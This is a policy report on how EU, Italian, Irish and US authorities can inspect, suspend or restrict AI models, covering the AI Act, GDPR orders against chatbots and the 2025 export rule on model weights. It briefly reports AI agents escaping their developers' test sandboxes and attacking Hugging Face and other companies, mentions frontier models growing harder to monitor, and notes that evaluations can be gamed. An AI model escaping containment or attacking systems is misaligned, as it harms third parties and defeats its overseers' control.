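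Fortune (2026) reported in August, about a month after OpenAI disclosed its role, that the company had asked California to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The passage that Engadget quotes does not say that developers should report what they find to the state. If SB 53 had required a report on the irregular activity in May, California could have known about it weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, but the emergency office still could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the test.

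## The European Union's powers over models in its market

The European Commission has much broader powers than California's emergency office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a general-purpose AI model itself and make the developer take it off the EU market. But developers do not need its approval to launch a model, and lawyers disagree about whether it can act while a model is still in testing.

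Article 88 of the AI Act gives these powers only to the Commission, which uses them through its AI Office. A national regulator cannot use the Act to order changes to a model, but it can ask the Commission to step in. The member states sit on the AI Board, which the AI Office must inform or consult at certain steps, but the Board is advisory and has no veto.

### From an alert to a withdrawal

| Article | Who acts | What they must show | What they can do |
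|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category | Send the AI Office a "qualified alert" |
| 91 | Commission | For anything beyond the documents the Act already requires, a need for the information to assess compliance | Demand documents and answers |
| 92 | AI Office, after consulting the Board | That documents were not enough to assess compliance, or that it is investigating a systemic risk | Test the model |
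| 93 | Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate; for risk mitigation, also an evaluation that raised serious concern | Require compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall |

Under the Act, a systemic risk is one that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or society across the EU.

The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. The panel can send an alert before anyone has suffered harm. Under *Article 90*, the alert must include a contact at the developer, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can start an inquiry without one. Companies that build products on another company's model can complain to the AI Office under Article 89.

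To check compliance, the Commission must first request documents. The European Commission's text of *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Act sets no standard deadline. If the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can test a model without requesting documents first.

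The European Commission's text of *Article 92* mentions access through an API and access to source code. In July 2026 the Commission adopted procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that describe much deeper access. The Commission can ask for the model weights, the servers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while they use it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the evaluators' work, since a developer who saw the test questions could train the model to pass.

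The AI Office can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Before it does, it must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify anyone. A strict ban would be hard to apply, because groups with experience of testing frontier models often gained it by working with the developers.

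The European Commission's text of *Article 93* allows the Commission to require mitigation only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model has no such condition. Read literally, it lets the Commission take a model off the market on less evidence than it needs to require mitigation. But EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so the EU's Court of Justice could annul a withdrawal if a milder step would have been enough.

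The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system stops further supply, while recalling it also means taking it back from existing users or disabling it for them. A developer that runs its model on its own servers could do both by blocking European accounts, but a developer that has published the weights can only stop distributing them itself. In either case, users outside the EU would keep access unless the developer chose to shut the model down everywhere.

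The Commission can fine a developer that refuses to comply with a request under Article 93. The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue". If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers during the dialogue to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. Under the procedural rules, it can reopen proceedings if the developer breaks the promise or the model's risks change significantly.

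Article 94 of the EU's AI Act gives developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). An authority must give its reasons, explain how to appeal and normally allow the developer at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. In urgent cases, it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. Before fining a developer, the Commission must allow at least 21 days for a response to its preliminary findings, and the developer can ask to see the file.

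Suppose the panel sends an alert on 1 September. The Commission gives the developer two weeks to produce documents and another two to open the model to evaluators, who test it for four weeks. The developer then has 10 working days to respond to a proposed withdrawal. Even if nobody asks for more time, the Commission does not order the withdrawal until 10 November, 10 weeks after the alert.

### Whether the powers apply before release

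Most duties under the Act depend on "placing on the market", which means first making a model available in the EU in the course of business. Offering access through an API counts, even if it is free. Article 2(8), in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before that point. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Recital 25, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, confirms that the exemption covers product-oriented testing, so a developer keeps it even if it plans to sell the model.

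Other parts of the Act are hard to reconcile with a complete exemption. A developer may have to notify the Commission of a large model before training starts. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The Commission says in its published questions and answers that many of the duties concern the development phase of models intended for the market.

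These provisions are mostly compatible. A developer that wants to release a model must document the model's training and assess its risks by the launch date, and it can do this only during development. If it abandons the model, it has supplied nothing to the EU market and has probably broken no rule by leaving that work unfinished. The duty to notify is the clearest exception, because its deadline can pass months before launch.

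Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, a category that excludes models still in development, and does not require developers to wait for an evaluation. When the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which overstates what the Act provides. The claim may hold for an unreleased update to a model already on sale in the EU, since the Commission treats a developer's later training as part of the same model. The AI Office can also ask about internal tests in a structured dialogue.

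The nearest thing to a pre-release power is in the July procedural rules, which took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Article 5(3) allows interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must show urgency because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It must also find prima facie, meaning on a first examination of the evidence, that the developer has infringed the Act. It can impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings.

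Danger alone is therefore not enough for the Commission to stop a release. Suppose a developer has notified the Commission on time and announces on Friday that it will release a model on Monday. Over the weekend, officials learn that the model gives expert help with biological weapons. They could argue that the developer has already failed in its duty to mitigate systemic risk. The developer would reply that this duty does not apply until Monday. If a court agreed with the developer, the Commission would have to wait for the launch before acting. Even if it then acted within hours, as it might for a model behind an API, that would be too late for published weights, because people could already have downloaded copies that cannot be recalled.

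A developer might also challenge the interim power itself. The Commission adopted the rules under clauses that let it set the details of evaluations and fine proceedings, and Articles 88 to 94 do not mention interim measures. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability and that the new rule only sets out how to do so in an emergency.

Whether the Act covers internal use is even less certain. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys an AI system internally, or once someone uses the system's outputs in the EU. On this reading, Article 2(8) exempts only work done before any deployment, such as pre-training and post-training.

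The argument works better for AI systems than for models. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers companies that place systems on the market or put them "into service", which includes a company's own use. For general-purpose AI models, it mentions only placing on the market. Recital 97 adds that the duties for models should not apply when a model is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An in-house coding agent might therefore count as a system under the Act without the model inside it falling under Articles 91 to 93.

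### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and takes the requests as a sign that it now expects developers to have their documents ready. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, through which it could learn about problems that a developer leaves out of its answers.

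Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". In some other areas of EU law, a company may decline to answer a simple request. But Article 91 has no voluntary version of the request, and developers "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. Stan notes that refusing is enough for a fine.

In October the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. The Italian technology news site Punto Informatico reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, had called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October. She told the panel about incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. The agents had attacked Hugging Face, several other companies, and websites in Europe, Australia and the United States. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked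 OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitored the use of their models.

By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more detail about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these requests, summarising a report by the news site Rapporteur.

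These questions could help the Commission decide whether to evaluate a model, but they did not oblige either company to change or pause anything. The same newsletter describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, to remove models from the market and impose fines. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare, for example about the computation they use. No evaluation, interim measure or withdrawal under these powers had become public by early December.

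### The dispute over models in testing

Some lawyers objected to the October questions, arguing that the Act covers only models already on the market. In a clarification quoted by Punto Informatico, a Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But the official said the Act would apply if a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The site wrote that this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

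The official's view makes practical sense, because an exemption for testing is based on the assumption that a test affects nobody outside the laboratory, but it has less support in the Act's text. A developer places a model on the market by supplying it, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers has not supplied that company with anything. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of AI systems outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant its agents to stay in a sandbox.

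The objection is also weaker for the Hugging Face agents that used GPT-5.6 Sol than for those that used an unreleased model. Article 2(8) exempts only testing done before a model reaches the market, so it would not cover tests of GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU.

Only the Court of Justice can settle the point finally, but the Commission may not need it settled to ask questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU and have continuing duties for them, including cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents. Officials can reasonably ask whether a failure in testing reveals a weakness that the released models share. They would need the broader reading to fine a company for what an unreleased model did or to order the company to stop a test.

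### Older models and the Digital Omnibus

According to the European Commission, the Act will not apply until 2 August 2027 to general-purpose AI models that developers placed on the market before 2 August 2025. OpenAI therefore has until then to make GPT-4.5 comply, but it got no extra time for GPT-5, which came out five days after the cut-off. The delay leaves older models that people still use outside the Act until 2027, but this matters less for the most dangerous abilities, because newer models have overtaken the older ones.

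The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It did not change Articles 88 to 94, but it gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, the finished products that people use. The AI Office now has sole charge of most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. It also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and policing.

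For these systems, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission first. The office can also order a company to preserve data and impose penalties for each day it disobeys certain orders. Articles 91 to 93 contain no power to enter a developer's premises.

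The new powers may still help the AI Office regulate models. Officials must use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the Act also contains the duties for models, so evidence from inspecting a chatbot could support a case about the model inside it. The AI Office can also restrict or withdraw the chatbot after telling the national authorities concerned. If a developer offers its model only through its own app, withdrawing the app would cut off European users as effectively as an order against the model.

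The Omnibus also makes the Commission responsible for checking certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. This is a pre-release power, because a company cannot lawfully sell such a system until it has passed. But the duties for these systems start only in December 2027. Among the systems the AI Office supervises, the Act also requires outside assessment mainly for biometric ones, such as some facial recognition tools, and a general-purpose chatbot can go on sale without it.

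## How European privacy regulators suspended and delayed AI chatbots

Italy's privacy regulator stopped two AI chatbots in early 2023, more than three years before the Commission could use its AI Act powers over models. The regulator relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on how organisations handle information about living people. The GDPR has no compute threshold, and it covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It also applies while a developer is collecting data and training a model, so a regulator can act long before release.

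### What the GDPR lets a regulator do

The GDPR (European Union, 2016) gives every national privacy regulator the same powers. The strongest, in Article 58(2)(f), is to limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. Processing covers almost anything done with the data, from collecting it to deleting it. A chatbot company processes personal data whenever someone signs up or types in a friend's name, so a ban usually forces it to close the service in that country. Regulators can also warn a company that its plans are likely to break the law, order it to erase data, or fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

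Article 36 comes closest to a review before launch. A company that plans risky processing must first assess how the processing could affect people. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company can't reduce, the company must consult the regulator before starting. The regulator has eight weeks to reply, or 14 in a complicated case, and can use any of its powers, including a ban. But the company writes the assessment itself. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Prior Consultation* confirms that the duty covers only risks that remain after safeguards, so a developer that considers its safeguards good enough does not have to consult the regulator.

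When a company operates across the EU, the regulator in the country of its main European office takes the lead. For many of the world's largest technology companies that country is Ireland, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). The lead regulator sends a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead regulator rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board, where all the national regulators sit, settles the dispute by a binding vote. This can take two and a half months, and the lead regulator then has a month to issue the decision. A contested case can last more than four months after the investigators have finished. From April 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025) will also set deadlines for the investigations themselves, normally 12 to 15 months. That is at least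 twice the time between the releases of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Article 66 of the GDPR lets any regulator concerned act immediately in exceptional circumstances, without waiting for the lead regulator, but only on its own territory and for at most three months. The regulator can also ask the European Data Protection Board for an urgent final decision, which the Board must make within two weeks.

A company with no office in the EU has no lead regulator, so any national regulator can act against it directly. Italy's regulator did so three times.

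### Italy's orders against Replika, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Replika is a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or romantic partner. On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Replika's American developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. Replika had no age check and gave answers unsuitable for children. The Garante also found that Luka could not base its use of children's data on a contract, because children cannot legally make one. The Garante suspended the order in June 2023 on condition that Luka made changes. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million over the missing legal basis, a poor privacy notice and the lack of age checks, and found that the checks Luka had since added were still weak.

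On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante's president signed an emergency order against OpenAI under Article 58(2)(f), which the full authority ratified on 8 April, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The leak drew attention to the service, but the Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for gathering so much of it to train its models, as La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia raccoglie illecitamente dati personali* (2023) reported. Its other objections were that ChatGPT gave false information about people and did not check users' ages, although OpenAI's terms required them to be at least 13. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) restated these concerns.

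The order required OpenAI to stop using Italians' data and gave it 20 days to explain what it had done to comply. OpenAI then blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. On 11 April the Garante set its terms for lifting the order. Its press release, *ChatGPT* (2023), gave OpenAI until 30 April to publish a proper privacy notice, name a legal basis for training, and give users and non-users ways to exercise their rights. OpenAI had longer to introduce age verification.

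ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after four weeks. OpenAI had added a notice, a form for people to object to the use of their data in training, and a button for users to confirm their age. It told the Garante that it could not yet correct false statements about people inside the model, so it offered to delete the information instead. The model was essentially the same as before, because none of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain it.

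DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was less cooperative. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked it what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data and opened an investigation. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, and anyone in Italy could still run a downloaded copy without sending DeepSeek any data. In June 2025 Berlin's privacy regulator asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app in Germany, saying that DeepSeek was unlawfully sending users' data to China.

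### The fine that a Rome court annulled

The Garante continued to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT's return and announced a €15 million fine on 20 December 2024, almost 21 months after the emergency order. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" and had not been open with users about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 leak, and it ordered the company to pay for a media campaign explaining how it trains its models.

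OpenAI never had to run the campaign, because the Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled all of it on 18 March 2026. The court decided the case on jurisdiction alone and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). OpenAI had no office in the EU when the Garante blocked ChatGPT. In February 2024, however, it made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, and the Irish regulator became its lead regulator. The Garante had passed any continuing breaches to the Irish regulator and kept the older ones.

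PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) treats the ruling as proof of a structural weakness in European enforcement. The ruling does seem to let a company move its case to another country by opening an office there during an investigation. There is also a reasonable argument for the one-regulator rule, since without it a developer could face some 30 parallel investigations of the same training run. But the rule disadvantages countries whose regulators want to act faster than the lead regulator. If the Garante wanted to block ChatGPT again today, it would normally have to use Article 66, and its order would lapse after three months.

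The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the OpenAI case the only final GDPR enforcement action against generative AI and sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". This count omits Luka's fine, but European regulators have still collected very little money from AI developers under the GDPR.

### What the block did to Italian programmers

The block on ChatGPT was sudden and affected only Italy, so economists could use it as a natural experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, and compared changes in Italy with those in other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the block and then recovered.

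Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a significant rise in Italians' interest in getting round the block, both in Google searches and in the use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. They concluded that people adapted quickly but lost working time while doing so.

The size of the loss is doubtful. A 50% fall on two days out of five, with normal output on the other three, would lower the week's output by 20%. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study, estimates a fall of 8.7% in the first week. It uses only that week because programmers who later bypassed the block would make the effect look smaller. It also notes that the rise in circumvention covers all Italian internet users, so it doesn't show how many programmers bypassed the block.

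Kreitmeir and Raschky's follow-up, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), studied over 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also runs on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout, so the studies measure the effect of losing one popular product, not AI help in general. The early 50% figure is probably a poor guide to how a longer suspension would affect productivity.

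The evidence on circumvention matters more for safety, because a person who wanted a chatbot's help with a crime would have had a stronger reason to get round the block than a programmer with a deadline.

### Delays after questions from Ireland

Ireland's Data Protection Commission prefers to talk to companies before they launch a product in Europe. Under a voluntary scheme, companies show it their plans and it tries to find serious risks. It discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies between 2021 and 2025, according to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. The regulator says that taking part gives a company no "advance approval", according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024*. A company can therefore launch without the regulator's consent, and the regulator can still act afterwards.

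Google delayed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard by about a month in 2023 after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. By May, Google offered Bard in 180 countries and territories, but none in the EU, where it planned to launch in mid-June. The regulator then said publicly that Google had told it of the plan only recently and had not provided an impact assessment or a detailed briefing. Bard became available in the EU on 13 July with clearer notices and more control for users, and Google agreed to report back to the regulator three months later.

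Meta's delay lasted longer. In May 2024 the company told European users of Facebook and Instagram that it would train its AI models on their public posts from 26 June. The Austrian campaign group noyb complained to 11 national regulators. On 14 June Meta paused the plan at the Irish regulator's request. It also held back its assistant, Meta AI, saying that without Europeans' data it could offer them only a second-rate version. Meta AI reached the EU in March 2025 with fewer features than in the United States, and it had not been trained on Europeans' posts.

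Neither company received a formal order, but both had good reason to agree. They depended on the same regulator for their other products and knew that it could open an inquiry or go to court.

### The court action over Grok

On 7 May 2024 X, the social network owned by Elon Musk, began using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok, without waiting for Ireland's Data Protection Commission. Talks with the commission failed to stop this, and in August it applied to Ireland's High Court under section 134 of the country's Data Protection Act. Kelly and O'Shea explain that this section lets the commission ask a judge to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing when people's rights need urgent protection. No lead regulator in the EU had taken such a step before, according to the commission's *DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*.

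The judge never had to rule on the application, because X agreed within days to stop using posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X halts data processing for AI model* (2024). In September X made the promise permanent and the regulator ended the case, according to The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*. The regulator had stopped X from training on these posts, but X had already used them for almost three months, and Grok remained available. In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully trained Grok on Europeans' posts.

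In January 2026, users found that Grok would turn ordinary photographs of real people, reportedly including minors, into sexual images. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) describes the scandal. The Irish regulator contacted X and opened a second inquiry in February. The inquiry covered whether X had carried out the impact assessment that the GDPR requires before risky processing, among other issues, according to TRT Haber's *İrlanda, Grok'un uygunsuz görüntüler ürettiği gerekçesiyle X hakkında soruşturma başlattı*. X announced restrictions, but Grok still produced sexual content on request, according to Mediafax's *Irlanda deschide o anchetă privind imaginile sexualizate generate de chatbotul Grok*. The inquiry could end in a fine or an order, but opening it did not suspend the image tool.

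The Irish regulator moved faster in November 2026. In late October, X had begun training models on information that its AI agent, Grok Bot, gathered about people who did not use it. For example, the agent can collect holiday photographs that someone sends to a friend who uses it. The regulator told X that this was a serious concern and asked it to stop. X confirmed that it had stopped, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). The regulator was also talking to a second company that planned similar training but had not started, according to The Insider's *Ирландский регулятор заставил компанию Илона Маска перестать обучать ИИ на данных*.

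### When training on personal data is lawful

These disputes all raised the question of whether a developer may train a model on personal data without asking each person, which the GDPR does not answer directly. The Irish regulator referred the question to the European Data Protection Board in September 2024, as the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC welcomes end of AI action against X* reported. The Board replied in December with Opinion 28/2024.

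The opinion allows such training in principle. A developer can rely on its "legitimate interest" if it passes a three-part test: the interest must be lawful and real, the developer must need the personal data to pursue it, and people's rights must not outweigh it. The last part depends on factors such as whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data and whether they can object.

The Board also considered whether a finished model contains personal data. It treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting training data about individuals, either by attacking the model or by asking it ordinary questions, is insignificant. The GDPR does not apply to the later use of an anonymous model, even if the developer broke the law in training it. If the model isn't anonymous, unlawful training can make its later use unlawful too. Under the opinion, a regulator may then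 order the developer to erase the data or, if a milder step would not be enough, the model itself.

Erasing a model would be a severe remedy, and the Garante did not order it for Replika, ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

Meta used the opinion to restart its plan. In April 2025 it announced that it would begin training on Europeans' public posts on 27 May, with a simpler objection form and more notice. The Irish regulator listed the improvements it had obtained and did not try to stop the company. A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction. The court refused on 23 May, finding after a summary examination that Meta had a legitimate interest, could not achieve its goal as effectively by less intrusive means, and had given users an effective way to keep their posts out. Hamburg's privacy regulator had been preparing an Article 66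 order for a three-month halt to the training in Germany, but dropped it after the ruling, and Meta began on schedule.

The Cologne judgment came from urgent proceedings, so another court could still decide differently after a full trial. For now, a large developer that gives notice and offers an opt-out has a good chance of being allowed to train on public posts in the EU. Regulators can rely less on the legal uncertainty that made companies cautious in 2023 and 2024.

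### A fast power with a narrow ground

| Product | What the regulator did | What the company had already begun | Length of the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | Emergency order | Public service in Italy | Over four months |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Emergency order | Public service in Italy | Four weeks |
| Bard, 2023 | Questions | Nothing in the EU | About a month |
| Meta AI, 2024 | Request | Nothing in the EU | Nine months for the assistant, 11 for training |
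| Grok, 2024 | Court application | Training on posts | Permanent for the posts concerned |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Emergency order | Public service; published weights | No end date |
| Grok Bot, 2026 | Request | Training on third parties' data | Began in November 2026 |

Regulators delayed launches only through questions and requests. They took formal steps only after people were using the product or the company was using the data. The law allows formal action earlier, since a regulator can warn a company about planned processing and can ban that processing during a prior consultation. But regulators seldom learn enough before launch to justify a formal order, and companies that share their plans early are the most likely to agree to a delay.

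When a regulator can act alone, it can move much faster under the GDPR than the Commission can under the AI Act. The Garante issued its ChatGPT order ten days after the leak and its DeepSeek order two days after first writing to the company. Both periods are shorter than the time the Commission must normally give a developer to respond under the AI Act. The GDPR also covers training that the AI Act may exempt as development before release.

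However, a regulator can use this power only to protect personal data. If a model trained on properly licensed scientific papers could design a dangerous virus, a privacy regulator could not stop the model because of that danger. Almost every chatbot handles some personal data, so the regulator might issue an order over a fault in the privacy notice, but it would have to lift the order once the developer corrected the notice. In April 2023 the Garante did not ask what a criminal could do with ChatGPT or require OpenAI to show that it was safe from such misuse.

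These delays also protected Europeans only as users and as people whose data a company wanted. Google was already offering Bard in most of the world while the Irish regulator waited for its documents. Keeping a model that can carry out cyberattacks off the European market does little to protect a hospital in Milan from an attacker using it in another country.

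## The 2025 US export rule on closed model weights

Many of the leading frontier developers are American, and the US government can restrict what they export. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put model weights under its export rules for the first time, according to Sidley's *New U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items* (2025). Developers would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models, those with unpublished weights, to much of the world. The rule never stopped a transfer, because a new administration announced two days before companies had to comply that it would not enforce it.

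### How an export licence works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the president to regulate exports of goods, software and technology, mainly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this under the Export Administration Regulations. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) summarises these regulations. It is a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The regulations cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so American controls still apply to an item after it has left the United States.

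The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips. An exporter looks up the item's number and checks whether that entry requires a licence for the destination. If it does, the exporter looks for a licence exception, a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions. If none applies, the exporter has to apply to BIS for a licence and wait for a decision.

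BIS decides license applications under a published review policy. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve, while under case-by-case review it starts with no presumption. BIS can change the policy without changing who must apply. For example, in January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

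Companies that export without a required licence can face large penalties. Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for unlicensed reexports. That was twice the value of the transactions and the most the law allows, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

### What the entry for weights covered

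The new control was part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with chips. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

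The rule created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* explains that exporters would need a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. Published weights were exempt. So were closed models less powerful than the best published one, which meant the threshold would rise as published models improved. The second exemption made sense because there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download an equally powerful one. It also meant that a foreign developer, including a Chinese one, could end the control on American models by publishing a more powerful one.

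BIS also claimed control over some weights that had never been in the United States. Under a foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad can need a US licence because the maker used American technology or equipment. In June 2026, BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million under such rules for supplying Huawei with sensors and software made in Germany. BIS added a rule of this kind for weights because many foreign companies were training advanced models on chips produced with US technology, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). A French developer that trained a large closed model on such chips in Norway could therefore have needed BIS's permission to send the weights to India.

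If a foreign customer rented computing power from an American company and used it to train a model large enough to fall under 4E091, the company had to treat this as a warning sign and check whether the customer could lawfully take the weights to its home country.

BIS gave theft as a main reason for the rule. A thief can copy weights and send them anywhere at once, but has to move and hide stolen chips. BIS thought that each foreign location holding weights added some risk, even in an allied country with good export controls. It cited intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts develop chemical or biological weapons, support powerful cyberattacks and make mass surveillance easier. But it accepted that American developers might need to keep models abroad to serve foreign customers well, so it did not try to keep all weights in the United States.

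### Two overseas data centres

Suppose a Californian developer wants to keep a copy of a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations on its Irish subsidiary's servers near Dublin. Sending the copy is an export, and 4E091 requires a licence for it. But Ireland was one of 18 places, most of them close US allies, eligible for an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The exception covered recipients in those places if their headquarters and ultimate parent company were also there or in the United States.

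The developer could therefore send the weights without applying for a licence, and no official would decide on the transfer beforehand. The developer would have to give the subsidiary the classification number and tell it in writing that the transfer relied on the exception. The exception would not apply if a Dubai company owned the Irish data centre and was to receive the weights, because the United Arab Emirates was not on the list.

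If the developer wanted to keep a copy with a Brazilian company in São Paulo, it would have had to apply, because Brazil was not on the list either. BIS said it would weigh the sensitivity of the destination, the performance of the model and the security measures the recipient had agreed to. Miller & Chevalier describe a presumption of approval for countries in this middle group, but they treat chips and weights together. For weights, the Trade Compliance Resource Hub reports a presumption of denial on every application, so BIS would probably have refused.

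The rule's security conditions applied to advanced models stored abroad, particularly where BIS saw a higher risk of diversion. It set no such conditions for weights that stayed in the United States, although hackers can steal those too.

### Access without the weights

The developer's Brazilian customers could still use the model through an API, with the weights on a server in the United States or Ireland. BIS intended this, writing that controlling the physical location of weights would preserve worldwide access through apps and APIs, "for which this rule imposes no new restrictions".

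The rule was therefore much better suited to stopping theft than to stopping misuse. A foreign intelligence service that obtained the weights could remove the safeguards and run the model in secret. Keeping the weights in well-guarded places makes them harder to steal, but it doesn't stop a criminal from opening an ordinary account and prompting the model into helping with a cyberattack.

The table follows the Californian developer through several decisions it might make about the same model.

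| What the developer does | Licence under the rule? |
|---|---|
| Sells access in the United States | No |
| Gives selected foreign partners access through an API | No |
| Sends an unreleased model to its own subsidiary in Dublin | Required, but the exception applies |
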